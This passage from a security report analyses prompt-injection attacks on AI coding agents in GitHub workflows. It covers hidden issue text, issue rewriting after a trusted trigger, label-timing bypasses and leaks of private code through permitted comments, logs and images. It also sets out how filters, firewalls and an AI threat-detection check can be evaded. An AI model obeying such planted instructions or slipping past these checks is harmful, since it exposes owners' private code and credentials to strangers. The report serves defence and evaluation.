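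The testers considered two kinds of attacker. One could only view the code and open issues, and had to wait for a developer to apply the tag. The other had write access to a repository that used the assistant. Both could use an issue to run their own commands on the assistant's servers. From there the testers could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories registered with the assistant.

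The tag did not stop an outsider once a developer had applied it. GitHub displays formatted text, but the assistant read the raw version, so an issue could contain instructions that the developer never saw. The team that built the assistant had argued that anyone who tags an issue consents to whatever the assistant does next. Eykholt and colleagues reasonably reject this because a person cannot consent to instructions that the page does not show.

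A check that requires write access would not stop an attacker who has that access in their own repository. If Acme had registered acme/billing with the same assistant, an attacker could have registered an unrelated repository, passed the check there and looked for the copy of acme/billing in the shared storage. No rule about who may start the agent in Acme's repositories would have prevented this.

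The test covered one product, whose source code the testers could read. The product ran open-source models from 2025 in an isolated copy of its production environment. A newer model might refuse more of the instructions, but it would not fix the shared storage.

Anthropic has fixed a flaw that an attacker could exploit even when a trusted person started the agent. According to *CVE-2026-47751* in the public vulnerability database OSV, the Claude Code action loaded tool settings from the pull request it was working on. A stranger could put a malicious settings file in a pull request and obtain the workflow's secrets when a privileged user or an automatic trigger ran Claude on it. Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), rates the flaw as moderate and lists version 1.0.74 as the first fixed version. Since that version, the action has loaded those settings from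 the branch the pull request targets, which the stranger does not control.

An attacker can also change the text after the trusted person has looked at it. RyotaK found a way to do this by combining two Claude workflows in one repository. Anyone could start the first, which sorted issues, and a stranger could use it to steal a token that edits issues. The stranger could then wait for a maintainer to open an issue that mentioned Claude, and rewrite it before the second workflow read it. The second workflow admitted only trusted users, but the attack passed that check because the maintainer had started the workflow.

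Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. In August 2026, Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* showed that this cutoff could be moved. When a maintainer started Claude by applying a label, the action looked up the label's time in the issue's history and could pick up a later use of the same label by somebody else. A collaborator with only the triage role could not start Claude, but could shift the cutoff and add text to the maintainer's run. In Jha's test, which used local repositories and made-up credentials, the maintainer asked Claude to record the latest release-approval value in a text file. The collaborator supplied their own value in a comment, and Claude wrote it to the file and committed it.

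The attack needs a workflow that starts on a label, a collaborator who can apply that label, and good timing. Anthropic rated it 7.5 out of 10, and there was no confirmed fix as of 24 August. Even a working cutoff would not stop hostile text that was already in the issue when the maintainer applied the label.

GitHub can also require a maintainer's approval before a workflow runs for an outside contributor, and the author of an agentic workflow can require approval with the `manual-approval` setting, according to GitHub. The agent can't start or leak anything until someone approves the run. Isbarov and colleagues point out that approval doesn't restrict the agent once it starts or remove anything harmful from the contribution.

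### The check and the three conditions

Suppose Acme runs an agent on every new issue in acme/site, gives it a token that also grants access to acme/billing, and lets it reply in public. Without a trigger check, a stranger can meet all three conditions by opening an issue, as often as they like. If Acme requires write access to start the agent, the stranger's issue doesn't start it. If the agent also reads only the issue that started it, and nobody else can edit that issue, the stranger's text never enters a session, so the check removes the first condition regardless of the model.

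Most useful agents read more than that. An employee might open an issue about a broken page, and the agent might search for earlier reports of the same fault and find one written by an attacker. The employee passed the check, but the agent is reading the attacker's text and can still open acme/billing and post in public. To prevent the leak, Acme would also have to keep outsiders' text away from the agent's tools.

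An attacker can also pass the check. For acme/billing, an attacker is anyone who has no right to read it, including the contractor who works only on acme/site. The contractor has write access to acme/site and can start the agent with their own request. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the `roles` setting checks a person's role only in the repository where the workflow runs, so it does not distinguish the contractor from an employee who is allowed to read the billing code. GitLab's composite identity would handle this case better.

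When a maintainer starts the agent on a stranger's issue, all three conditions can still hold, so the check makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out. An attacker can try an unattended workflow again and again, while one who needs a maintainer has to write an issue that somebody finds worth assigning. A limit on the number of runs is weaker. GitHub's example allows five runs an hour, or 120 attempts a day. Eykholt and colleagues note that anyone could also install the assistant they tested on a personal repository and refine an attack there before using it on a more valuable target.

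A team that needs its agent to answer everyone can lift the check without exposing acme/billing if the session has no access to private data. Acme could do this with an agentic workflow in acme/site that has `roles: all`, the default token and no extra credential. It could then run a second workflow that reads the billing code and admits only employees who may read that code. RyotaK's attack shows why the open workflow must not be able to write or edit anything the restricted one will read: a stranger could use the first to pass instructions to the second.

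## Whose text the agent may read

A trigger check can stop a stranger from starting the agent, but the agent may still read the stranger's text when an employee starts it. GitHub has therefore added filters that withhold text from the agent based on who wrote it. If such a filter removed everything written by people who cannot read acme/billing, the first of the three conditions would not be met, no matter how the model responds to hostile instructions.

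### Filtering by author instead of content

A content filter removes text that looks like an attack. GitHub's MCP server has had one, on by default, since December 2025. According to GitHub, it strips invisible characters, unsafe HTML and text hidden in the markup of code blocks before the model receives an issue or pull request. This helps against attacks a person can't see on the page, but it would not have stopped GitLost, where the request was in plain, visible English.

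Judging text by its visible wording is harder because attackers can rephrase it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, adds that attackers can split an attack across several fields or surround it with harmless text, and that maintainers have to keep deciding how many legitimate posts they can tolerate losing.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a study of hidden text on GitHub, Nakibly and Babo (2026) report that manual review confirmed 32 of the 1,019 items a language model had labelled as attacks. The model had put another 11 real attacks in a different category. It saw only each item's title and hidden text, so a purpose-built filter could do better. But real attacks are so rare that even a good filter would raise mostly false alarms.

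An author filter checks the writer's relationship to the repository rather than the wording of the text, so an attacker can't get past it by rephrasing. However, it also hides text written by well-meaning outsiders from the agent.

### Lockdown mode, call by call

GitHub added lockdown mode to its MCP server in December 2025, seven months after the Invariant Labs demonstration. GitHub presented the mode as protection against prompt injection and did not connect it to the demonstration. When a user turns on this optional mode, the server shows text from a public repository only if the text's author has push access to that repository.

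| What the agent requests | Call | Result when the author lacks push access |
|---|---|---|
| One issue | `issue_read:get` | Error |
| One pull request | `pull_request_read:get` | Error |
| An issue's comments | `issue_read:get_comments` | The server drops those comments |
| An issue's sub-issues | `issue_read:get_sub_issues` | The server drops those sub-issues |
| A pull request's comments | `pull_request_read:get_comments` | The server drops those comments |
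| Comments on particular lines of code | `pull_request_read:get_review_comments` | The server drops those comments |
| A pull request's reviews | `pull_request_read:get_reviews` | The server drops those reviews |

Comments that the server drops are harder for the developer to notice than an error, because the agent gets a shorter thread and may answer as if it were complete.

GitHub's launch list doesn't include calls that list a repository's issues or open its files. The user in the Invariant Labs demonstration asked about open issues in general, so Acme should test what a listing returns before relying on this mode.

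Lockdown mode doesn't filter private repositories, presumably because the owner has given access to everyone who can post in one. That reasoning is weaker for acme/partners, where the web design agency's employees can also write issues. Lockdown mode will pass those issues to the agent.

### Two repairs to lockdown mode

The server originally checked whether an author had push access by requesting the repository's list of collaborators from GitHub. GitHub returns that list only for tokens with write or administrator access. For other tokens, typically including GITHUB_TOKEN and GitHub App tokens, it returned an empty list without an error, so lockdown mode treated every author as lacking push access and hid everything. In April 2026 GitHub changed the check to look up the individual author's permission level, which it expected to work with any valid token.

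The security company Aikido lists the same change, in version 1.0.3, as a fix for a high-risk vulnerability. GitHub described a check that hid too much, but Aikido warns that the old code could also have let malicious users past the filter. Aikido's list of affected versions starts at 0.0.1, long before lockdown mode existed, so at least the range is too wide.

The new check has a similar problem to the old one. For Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a developer turned on lockdown mode in August and requested two issues from GitHub's public repository for the server, one written by a stranger and the other apparently by a maintainer. Both requests failed with the same error because the developer's token wasn't allowed to look up other people's permissions there. Refusing when in doubt is safe, but a developer who uses an agent to study other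 people's projects will get almost nothing from those projects' issues with lockdown mode on, and will probably turn it off.

The other fix was for organisations whose users share one MCP server over HTTP. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), the server created one store of permission lookups when the first user signed in, then used that user's credentials for everyone else's lookups. The flaw affected versions from 0.22.0 until GitHub fixed it in 1.1.2. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) dates the advisory to 25 June and rates the flaw's severity as medium, 6.0 out of 10.

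Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that the server treated every user as the first one to sign in. Lockdown mode always shows users their own posts, so a post by the first user could pass the filter in a colleague's session, even in a repository where that user had no push access. The server also used the first user's access to determine which repositories were private, and lockdown mode doesn't filter private repositories. An attacker needed an account on the shared server and had to sign in before anyone else. Later users received wrong answers based on the first user's token, but did not receive the token itself.

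### Integrity filtering

GitHub Agentic Workflows also used lockdown mode. In March 2026, GitHub told workflow authors to turn it on or off explicitly in public repositories. Turning it on required an extra token, and the workflow failed without one. Authors who wanted protection from strangers therefore had to add the kind of credential that made GitLost possible, though GitHub suggested a fine-grained token with read permissions.

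By the end of May, GitHub's documentation described a replacement called integrity filtering, which needs no extra token. The gateway between the agent and GitHub's tools assigns each issue, comment, pull request or commit one of five trust levels. It removes anything below the minimum the workflow's author sets with `min-integrity`, and logs the removal.

| Level | What earns it |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
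| `approved` | Content from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from branches inside a public repository; everything in private repositories; trusted bots such as Dependabot |
| `unapproved` | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Content from everyone else, including people new to GitHub |
| `blocked` | Content from accounts the workflow's author has blocked |

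If the author sets no minimum, GitHub applies `approved` in public repositories and no minimum in private ones. GitHub documented this before Levi published GitLost in July, and GitHub Next describes the feature as a response to spam and prompt injection in general.

The `approved` level is looser than lockdown mode in one respect, because a collaborator may not have push access. It can also be too strict. Nakibly and Babo point out that GitHub reports an organisation's member as only a contributor if the membership is private. As a result, the agent might never see issues from an Acme employee whose membership is private.

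Workflow authors can adjust the level of particular people and items. The gateway starts with the level from the table and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item is `blocked`.
2. If the item has a refusal label, it drops to `none`.
3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, it rises to at least `approved`.
4. If the item has an approval label, it rises to at least `approved`.
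5. Otherwise, the level stays the same.

Since version 0.68.2, authors have also been able to let emoji reactions change an item's level. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart from someone at the `approved` level or above raises an item to `approved`, and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to `none`. According to GitHub Next, disapproval overrides trusted users, approval labels and favourable reactions, and a block overrides everything. GitHub's rules above omit reactions and GitHub Next's explanation omits refusal labels, so it is unclear whether a thumbs-up could restore an issue that someone had refused with a label.

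### A stranger's issue before and after a label

Suppose Acme runs a workflow in acme/site with the automatic minimum of `approved`. Its approval label is `agent-approved`, and its refusal label is `needs-security-review`. Someone with no history in the project opens an issue.

| What has happened | Rule that applies | Level | Does the agent receive the issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger opens the issue | None | `none` | No |
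| A maintainer adds `agent-approved` | Approval label | `approved` | Yes |
| A colleague also adds `needs-security-review` | Refusal label | `none` | No |
| Acme blocks the stranger's account | Block list | `blocked` | No |

An agent that requests the open issues gets a list without this one until the issue has the label, and then it gets the full text. The log records the stranger's account name, the tool the agent used and why the issue was removed, so Acme can see what was left out.

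The maintainer may have approved text they never saw, because the issue could contain HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent may receive. The stranger can also edit the issue later, and none of the five rules depends on when the text last changed. RyotaK's attack on Claude Code workflows exploited a similar gap between a trusted person's action and the agent's reading of the text.

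Acme also has to be careful about who can apply the label. One of GitHub Next's examples uses `triaged` as an approval label, and a team might let an automated triage agent apply a label like that. A stranger could then write an issue that gets the triage agent to apply the label, which would approve the issue for a more powerful agent.

The filtering has a smaller gap in steps that run before the agent. Some workflows use GitHub's command-line program to collect issues in advance, and a proxy filters those requests by minimum level and repository, but not by block list or label. In a workflow with a minimum level of `none`, a blocked account's text could therefore end up in a file that the agent reads later.

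### Copilot and the body of an assigned issue

The Copilot cloud agent ignores comments from people without write access. According to enggist's *How GitHub’s agentic security principles make our AI agents*, which summarises GitHub's November 2025 principles, the agent should gather context only from authorised users. Read broadly, this would also exclude issues written by strangers.

GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents says that the task given in an issue becomes part of the prompt sent to the model. A maintainer who assigns a stranger's issue to Copilot therefore puts the stranger's text in the prompt. The precaution Microsoft lists against prompt injection is to filter out hidden characters, which leaves the visible text in place. Guan's "Comment and Control" attack reached Copilot through hidden text in an assigned issue, so Acme shouldn't count on the filter to catch every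 method of hiding text.

Assigning an issue to Copilot therefore has much the same effect as adding an approval label. The comment rule prevents strangers from adding instructions underneath an issue that an employee wrote, but it doesn't protect against an issue whose original text was malicious.

### Why the filter did not stop GitLost

An automatic minimum of `approved` should have kept a stranger's issue in a public repository from reaching the agent in GitLost. The public evidence doesn't establish why the request got through, but three explanations are plausible.

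The automatic minimum may not have been in force during Levi's test. MCP Directory's analysis shows that the workflow's author had set no minimum. The compiled workflow had a placeholder for one, which the system would fill in when the run began, so some form of the filter existed by then, but the value it used does not appear. The workflow also ran version 0.32.0 of GitHub's MCP server, which is older than the April repair, and the documentation describing the automatic minimum dates from the end of May.

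Alternatively, the filter may have worked as GitHub intended. Noma owned the repositories, so its researchers may have opened the issue from the owner's account. The issue would then have qualified as `approved`, and the gateway would have correctly let it through. In that case, GitLost shows little about how the filter handles issues from strangers.

The most worrying explanation is that the issue bypassed the gateway. The gateway filters what GitHub's tools return to the agent, but a workflow that starts on an issue can copy the title and body straight into the agent's instructions. Levi says the workflow read both but doesn't say how they reached the model. If the workflow copied them in, the filter would fail the same way whenever a maintainer assigned a stranger's issue.

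Acme could probably tell which explanation is right from the run's log and the trust level of the account that opened the issue. It can also test its workflow by having an outside account open a harmless issue, assigning it, and checking whether the agent can repeat the issue's text.

The filter wouldn't have withheld the private README in any case, since everything in a private repository counts as `approved`. GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories, because it doesn't yet enforce the secrecy labels that track private data.

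### Who writes hidden text for agents

Nakibly, of the security company Radware and the Technion, and Babo, also of Radware, measured how often people plant text for agents on GitHub. They collected every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026, about 95 million, and added a sample of older items and comments for a total of 142.7 million. They searched these for HTML comments and found hidden text in 3.4% of the items, most of it harmless notes and template instructions. Two rounds of classification by language models, a check against each project's templates and a manual review of 5,251 items left 2,281 pieces of hidden text aimed at AI agents, about 16 per million items.

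Only 43 of these uses of hidden text were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. In the rest, projects used it to coordinate their own agents, tell an AI reviewer how to write, or restrict what contributors' agents may do.

| Purpose | Total | By owners, members or collaborators | By contributors | By people with no association | By project bots, or author unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
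| Coordinating the project's own agents | 1,519 | 1,135 | 299 | 3 | 82 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 132 | 181 | 29 | 32 |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 146 | 150 | 34 | 15 |
| Attack | 43 | 6 | 0 | 29 | 8 |

This pattern supports filtering by author, since outsiders wrote most of the attacks and almost none of the coordination messages. But a minimum of `approved` could exclude legitimate messages, because the 299 coordination messages from "contributors" came from people the researchers had identified as project leads.

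The average rate understates the danger to well-known projects. Nineteen of the attacks targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies, including four on Google's Gemini CLI repository. In 24 cases the text addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts issues. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could only have learned by reading the project's workflow. The most common aim, in 19 cases, was to steal the agent's credentials. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove a flaw.

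Few projects delete the attacks afterwards. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read that text.

Nakibly and Babo also gave each of the 43 attacks to five current models with simulated tools. Four models carried out none of them. The fifth, the small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out eight at least in part, but none after the researchers removed the HTML comments. They tried each attack only once on each model, so the zeros are weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who keeps trying. Luna's result matters because a cheap, fast model is a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue.

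Removing all HTML comments would also break the coordination messages, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only those that outsiders write. Their counts are a minimum because they leave out attacks in visible text, such as the one in GitLost.

### What a triage agent has to read

Triage means reading strangers' reports, so in March GitHub listed it among the workflows that could safely run without lockdown mode if they had other safety controls. The list also included planning, spam detection and public dashboards. For integrity filtering, GitHub recommends a minimum level of `unapproved` for community triage and `none` for spam detection, with a person reviewing the spam results before anyone applies them.

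Judging by who wrote them, `unapproved` would have hidden at least 29 of the study's 43 attacks from an agent that used it. It would also hide every bug report from a customer who had never contributed code, and for a company like Acme those may be most of the reports. Contributors qualify as `unapproved`, so an attacker could get around it by having a maintainer accept a spelling correction to the documentation. First-time contributors also qualify, which suggests that an attacker might only need to open a pull request.

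Acme could have a person read each new issue and label the safe ones, but sorting new issues was the work it wanted the agent to do. Its remaining option is to keep private data out of the agent's session, as with a workflow that anyone can start.

### Routes that remain

An author filter doesn't stop malicious text posted from a trusted account. GitHub Next gives the example of an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, since everything posted from it still counts as `approved`. An attacker who already has access doesn't need to take over an account. The contractor who works only on acme/site passes both lockdown mode and integrity filtering, and could use an issue to ask the agent for the billing code.

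Trusted accounts also post text that other people wrote. An employee may paste a customer's error report into a new issue, and the gateway will rate the whole issue by the employee's standing. Dependabot's pull requests often quote release notes from the library they update, so the library's maintainers can get text to the agent under a trusted bot's name.

A merged change gets the highest level, whoever wrote it. A stranger might submit a useful correction to acme/site that includes a few sentences addressed to agents, deep in a long documentation file. If the maintainer misses them and merges the change, even a workflow with the strictest minimum, `merged`, will let the agent read them. Reviewers look for faulty code and may not consider that prose can do damage.

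Both filters also depend on the author's standing in the repository where the text appears, which may not be Acme's. Anyone who creates a public repository owns it, so their issues there count as `approved` and their files as `merged`. Nakibly and Babo found one account that had planted the same hidden instructions in issues in eleven of its own repositories, to target the agents of anyone working on them. If an employee's issue in acme/site linked to an attacker's repository, the agent could follow the link and read instructions there that the gateway treated as trustworthy, unless `allowed-repos` limited GitHub's tools to acme/site.

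## What the agent may write

Hostile text can still reach an agent through a merged file or an error report an employee pastes in, so Acme also needs to control where the agent can send what it has read. If the agent cannot write anywhere the attacker can read, the third condition is not met and the leak is prevented.

### Read-only mode

GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that removes every tool that changes something on GitHub. Developers turn it on with the `--read-only` flag or an environment variable if they run the server locally, or by adding a header to the configuration if they use GitHub's hosted server. The agent can still read issues, pull requests and code, but it loses the tools for commenting, opening issues, pushing files and creating repositories. According to GitHub (2026), the mode overrides other settings, so the server leaves out a write tool even if the user requests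 it by name.

Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes a July test in which a developer started the server in read-only mode and sent it a direct request to create a repository. The request failed with an "unknown tool" error. The server removes write tools based on a label that GitHub's programmers attach to each tool, so a write tool mislabeled as read-only would stay available.

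A token without write permission gives a firmer guarantee than read-only mode, because GitHub itself refuses the write. Read-only mode, like a session lock, affects only the requests that pass through it and does not change the token's permissions. The token has to be fine-grained, because the `repo` scope that lets a classic token read private code also lets it write. With a fine-grained token, the server still shows the agent every tool, but GitHub rejects the calls that the token does not permit (GitHub, 2026).

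A fault in the server shows why it helps to use both `--read-only` and a token without write permission. When an organisation ran the server over HTTP, the server ignored `--read-only` and the other limits set at start-up. Such a token would still have blocked writes. GitHub's fix, described in *feat(http): enforce static CLI flags as upper bound for per-request filtering*, lets individual requests narrow the start-up limits but not widen them.

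GitHub already offered read-only mode before August 2025 and doesn't connect it to a disclosure. A GitHub guide from that period recommends the mode for code reviews "where you want context without risk". That description is fair for the risk of unwanted code changes, but a read-only agent can still leak what it reads if it has another way to send data out.

### Choosing individual tools

A user can also choose which tools the server offers. GitHub groups them into toolsets, such as `issues`, `pull_requests` and `actions`, and turns on five by default. Since December 2025, users of the hosted server have also been able to select individual tools. GitHub (2025) promoted this mainly as a way to save space in the model's input, since loading three to ten common tools instead of the defaults cuts the space tools use by roughly 60–90%.

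For Acme, the main security benefit is removing output channels it doesn't need. One toolset creates gists, which are text snippets that a user can share without touching a repository, so a rule limiting which repositories the agent can write to could miss them. Another can assign work to Copilot with custom instructions, so a misled agent could pass instructions to a second agent.

Tool selection is coarse, however. In October 2025 GitHub merged the tools for creating and updating issues into one, `issue_write` (GitHub, 2025). Acme therefore cannot use tool selection to let an agent correct an existing issue without also letting it open new ones. Tool selection also does not limit which repositories the agent can use a tool on. If the token covers both acme/billing and acme/site, the agent can read files in either.

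### Acme's assistant in read-only mode

Suppose a developer at Acme runs a coding assistant with a token for both repositories and turns on read-only mode. The assistant can also run commands and fetch web pages. The developer asks for a summary of the open issues in acme/site, and one of the issues contains instructions from a stranger.

The assistant reads the issue and then opens a file in acme/billing, which it can do because both actions are reads. It cannot post a comment through GitHub's MCP server because the server gives it no tool for that. But if GitHub's command-line program is signed in on the same computer, the assistant can use it to post the comment. The assistant can also send the file to the stranger's web server.

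Acme then adds a network firewall that limits which internet addresses the agent's programs can contact. Suppose it works like the Copilot cloud agent's firewall, which always allows GitHub's own addresses and covers only commands the agent runs in a shell.

| Way out | Read-only mode alone | With the firewall |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Closed | Closed |
| GitHub's command-line program | Open | Open, because the firewall allows GitHub |
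| A command that contacts the stranger's server | Open | Closed |
| A second MCP server that can post or fetch | Open | Open, because the firewall does not cover it |
| An image in the assistant's reply | Open if the app loads images from the web | Still open, because the app requests the image |

The assistant replies to the developer, who is allowed to read the billing code, so including the code in the reply doesn't by itself leak it. The code can still leak if the app automatically loads images from outside servers, as GitLab's Duo chat did before the 2025 patch, or if the developer pastes the summary into a public issue without noticing what it contains.

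Signing out of GitHub's command-line program doesn't fully close that route. The stranger's text could supply a token for the stranger's own account, and a firewall that checks only a request's destination can't block it based on whose token it carries. Package registries, where developers download code libraries, pose a similar problem because many also accept uploads.

Acme could close the leak by running the assistant in a container that can reach only the model's provider and the read-only GitHub server. It would also have to remove any other MCP server that can send data out and stop the app from loading images from external sites. An attacker who controlled every tool call could then still read acme/billing, but could show its contents only to the developer.

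The same set-up would not protect private text in a GitHub Actions workflow in acme/site, because the run's log is public and neither read-only mode nor a firewall keeps private text out of it.

### The firewall around Copilot

GitHub turns on the Copilot cloud agent's firewall by default, partly, it says, to prevent data leaks. The default list of permitted addresses includes common package registries and container image hosts. Since April 2026, organisation administrators have been able to set the firewall rules for all their repositories at once. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) says this helps with large deployments and doesn't link the change to a disclosure.

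GitHub acknowledges that the firewall does not apply to MCP servers or to the steps that prepare the agent's environment, and that sophisticated attacks may get around it. The MCP exception matters if Acme connects more tools. GitHub says that, by default, Copilot's GitHub MCP server uses a token that can only read the current repository, and Copilot's browser tool can open only pages inside the agent's own environment. An administrator can replace that token with a broader one or add other servers, and Copilot then uses their tools without asking for approval.

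The firewall's warnings may leak private text. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds the blocked address and the command to the agent's pull request. If the agent had put private text in the address, a warning in a public repository could publish that text, unless GitHub removes it first. Acme could test this with a made-up value in place of private text.

GitHub has a sandbox in public preview for Copilot's command-line agent on a developer's own computer. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing* explains that the operating system restricts the agent's shell commands and its local MCP servers, which the cloud agent's firewall does not cover. The sandbox would help prevent a leak only if Acme's settings also blocked the network routes the agent could use.

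### How safe outputs work

Read-only mode doesn't work for a workflow that has to answer issues. GitHub Agentic Workflows handles this with safe outputs, a declared list of writes that a program checks and carries out for the agent. GitHub added safe outputs as a general defence against misled agents before Levi published GitLost.

Suppose Acme wants a workflow in acme/site to reply to each new issue with one comment.

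1. The workflow's author lists `add-comment` under `safe-outputs`, with a maximum of one. GitHub's compiler turns the list into tools for the agent.
2. During the run, the agent calls the comment tool with its proposed text. A program checks that the request has the right fields and adds it to a file. Nothing has appeared on GitHub yet.
3. After the agent has finished, a separate job gives the file to a second AI agent, which looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, or if the check itself breaks down, no write goes ahead.
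4. Another job, which has permission to write, checks the request's form again and counts the requests of each type. If there are too many, it rejects the whole batch.
5. The same job cleans the text, removes links to sites that Acme has not approved and confirms that the target repository is allowed.
6. If every check succeeds, the job posts the comment.

The agent never holds a credential with write access. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the checks to finish before any request reaches GitHub, so a failed check can't leave a write half-finished. The job can write only to the workflow's own repository unless the author permits others.

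The default limits allow few writes per run, but each can be large. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow that may create issues can create one per run, with a body of up to 65,000 characters, or about 1,600 lines of code at 40 characters a line. The agent can also attach up to ten text files to the issue, each up to one megabyte, unless the workflow's author lowers the limit.

If an author leaves out the `safe-outputs` section, GitHub still lets the agent create one issue to report its results. In a public repository, that issue is enough to leak information. The author has to set `create-issue: false` to remove this default.

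### Why one comment is enough

Suppose Acme's reply workflow has a token that can also read acme/billing. A stranger opens an issue, and the agent proposes a comment containing a file from that repository.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the list permit this type of write? | Yes, it permits comments |
| Is it within the limit? | Yes, it is the only comment |
| Is it in the right place? | Yes, it answers the issue that started the run |
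| Does it link to an unapproved site? | No |
| Does it contain a password or token? | No |
| Does the second AI agent object? | That depends on the model |

By default the agent can comment only on the issue that started the run, which stops it from posting elsewhere in the project. But if a stranger wrote that issue, the agent can post private code there for them to read without breaking any fixed rule. GitLost used a permitted comment this way. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* offers a defensive template that also allows one comment, which is sensible only if the agent cannot read anything private.

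The second AI agent could still catch the leak. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, however, it sees only the proposed writes and the workflow's instructions, not the repositories, so it can't compare the comment with acme/billing to find out where the text came from. GitHub's *Threat Detection* lists only three kinds of finding: prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious changes. Ordinary private code is neither a credential nor a malicious change. The check might recognise the stranger's instructions as prompt injection, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent that followed them, so it may well make the same mistake. A workflow author can add conventional scanners to this job, but those have no general way to recognise private prose either.

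Acme could let the agent write much less than a comment. If the agent may only choose among eight existing labels, each label is either on or off, so the agent can convey eight bits per issue, or about one character of text. An attacker could use the labels to learn whether a particular customer appears in the billing notes, but copying a file this way would take thousands of issues. The author would have to keep the setting that creates missing labels turned off, because otherwise the agent could write private text as the name of a new label.

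Even then, private data can still leak through the run's log. GitHub always gives the agent a tool for recording that it had nothing to do, and the agent can put free text in that message. The specification lists public logs among the places where private data can end up. In a public repository, safe outputs alone therefore reduce the risk of a leak but do not eliminate it.

Acme could close it by moving the workflow to a private repository, acme/ops. There, a scheduled workflow could read the issues in acme/site, consult acme/billing and write its draft replies as issues in acme/ops, and its logs would be private too. If everyone who can read acme/ops can also read acme/billing, and the firewall leaves the agent no other outlet, a misled agent has nowhere to publish the code. Customers would wait longer for an answer because an employee would have to post it. GitHub has also added rules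 that depend on what the agent has already read, which could make such a complete separation unnecessary.

### Push protection for MCP calls

Push protection is GitHub's check for passwords, keys and tokens in material that someone is about to publish. In August 2025 GitHub extended it to its hosted MCP server, which now scans what an agent puts into a tool call involving a public repository and blocks the call if it finds a credential. The check is free and on by default. GitHub has since added it for private repositories covered by its paid Advanced Security product.

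This came three months after the Invariant Labs demonstration. GitHub described it as a defence against prompt injection but did not mention that disclosure. The scanner would not have stopped that attack, which exposed personal details and project names, not credentials. It recognises many credentials by their distinctive format, such as a fixed opening followed by a long string of random characters. But nothing in the text of a function that calculates a customer's discount, for example, shows that it came from a private repository. GitHub warned in the announcement that the feature won't stop leaks of anything other than secrets.

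Push protection is still worth having, because a leaked token can do more damage than a leaked file. But a persistent attacker may get past it by having the agent disguise the credential first, which is how Guan's attack on Copilot defeated a different GitHub scanner. GitHub says a user can also override a block if push protection is on for their account or for the repository.

GitHub's MCP server has a second, similarly named feature that lets an agent request a scan for secrets before committing code. The feature entered preview in March 2026, and GitHub (2026) made it generally available in May for repositories with its paid Secret Protection product. It helps a careful developer find mistakes, but a misled agent could skip the scan.

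### Asking a person first

Many assistants ask the user for approval before calling a tool. This could stop a leak if the approval prompt shows the whole comment and where it will go, and the user recognises the text as private. It doesn't protect users who have chosen "always allow". Milanta and Beurer-Kellner raised this objection in the Invariant Labs demonstration but gave no figure for how many users choose that setting.

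Fewer prompts might make people read the remaining ones more carefully. According to GitHub's guide to its MCP server, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor skips the prompt for read-only tools. The developer at Acme would see no prompt when the assistant opened acme/billing, and one when it tried to comment in acme/site. That prompt comes at the right time, but the developer would have to notice billing code in the comment without having been told that the assistant had read any.

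Hosted agents usually run unattended. GitHub warns administrators that Copilot's cloud agent does not ask for approval before using the MCP servers they configure. In its specification for agentic workflows, GitHub argues that manually approving each write creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. The `manual-approval` setting requires someone to approve the start of a run, before the agent has proposed any comment to review.

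Workflow authors can also use a staged mode, which shows what the agent would write without writing it. GitHub lists this among its defences because a person can inspect the result first. But the preview appears in the run summary, and anyone can see a public repository's runs. If Acme used staged mode in acme/site to check for leaked billing code, strangers could probably read the code as soon as the reviewer could. Drafts in a private repository such as acme/ops avoid this problem, because only people allowed to read them can see them until an employee posts the reply. That employee may still overlook a private detail, so approval makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out.

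## Keeping private data out of public repositories

Safe outputs check what kind of write an agent proposes and where it will go, but not where the text came from, so a permitted comment can publish a private file. Information-flow control addresses this with a program outside the model that tracks which private sources the agent has read and blocks writes that would carry their contents somewhere less private.

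The program doesn't check the wording, so an agent that has read acme/billing can't get that repository's code past the program by paraphrasing, translating or encoding it. By contrast, GitHub's push protection checks only the text.

### Secrecy labels

GitHub Agentic Workflows uses decentralised information-flow control. According to GitHub Next, each agent and each piece of data carries two labels, each of which is a set of tags. The integrity label records how much to trust the data, and GitHub built integrity filtering on it. The secrecy label records which private sources the data came from.

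Write S(x) for the secrecy label of x. Two rules govern an agent a and a resource r, such as a repository:

- The agent may read r only if S(r) ⊆ S(a).
- The agent may write to r only if S(a) ⊆ S(r).

The read rule lets an agent read a private source only if the agent already carries that source's tag. The write rule lets it write only to a destination that carries every tag the agent carries.

Let b be the tag for acme/billing. Then S(acme/billing) = {b}, and S(acme/site) = ∅, because anyone can read acme/site. An agent at Acme could start with either of two labels:

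| Agent's secrecy label | Read acme/site | Read acme/billing | Write to acme/site | Write to acme/billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| {b} | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

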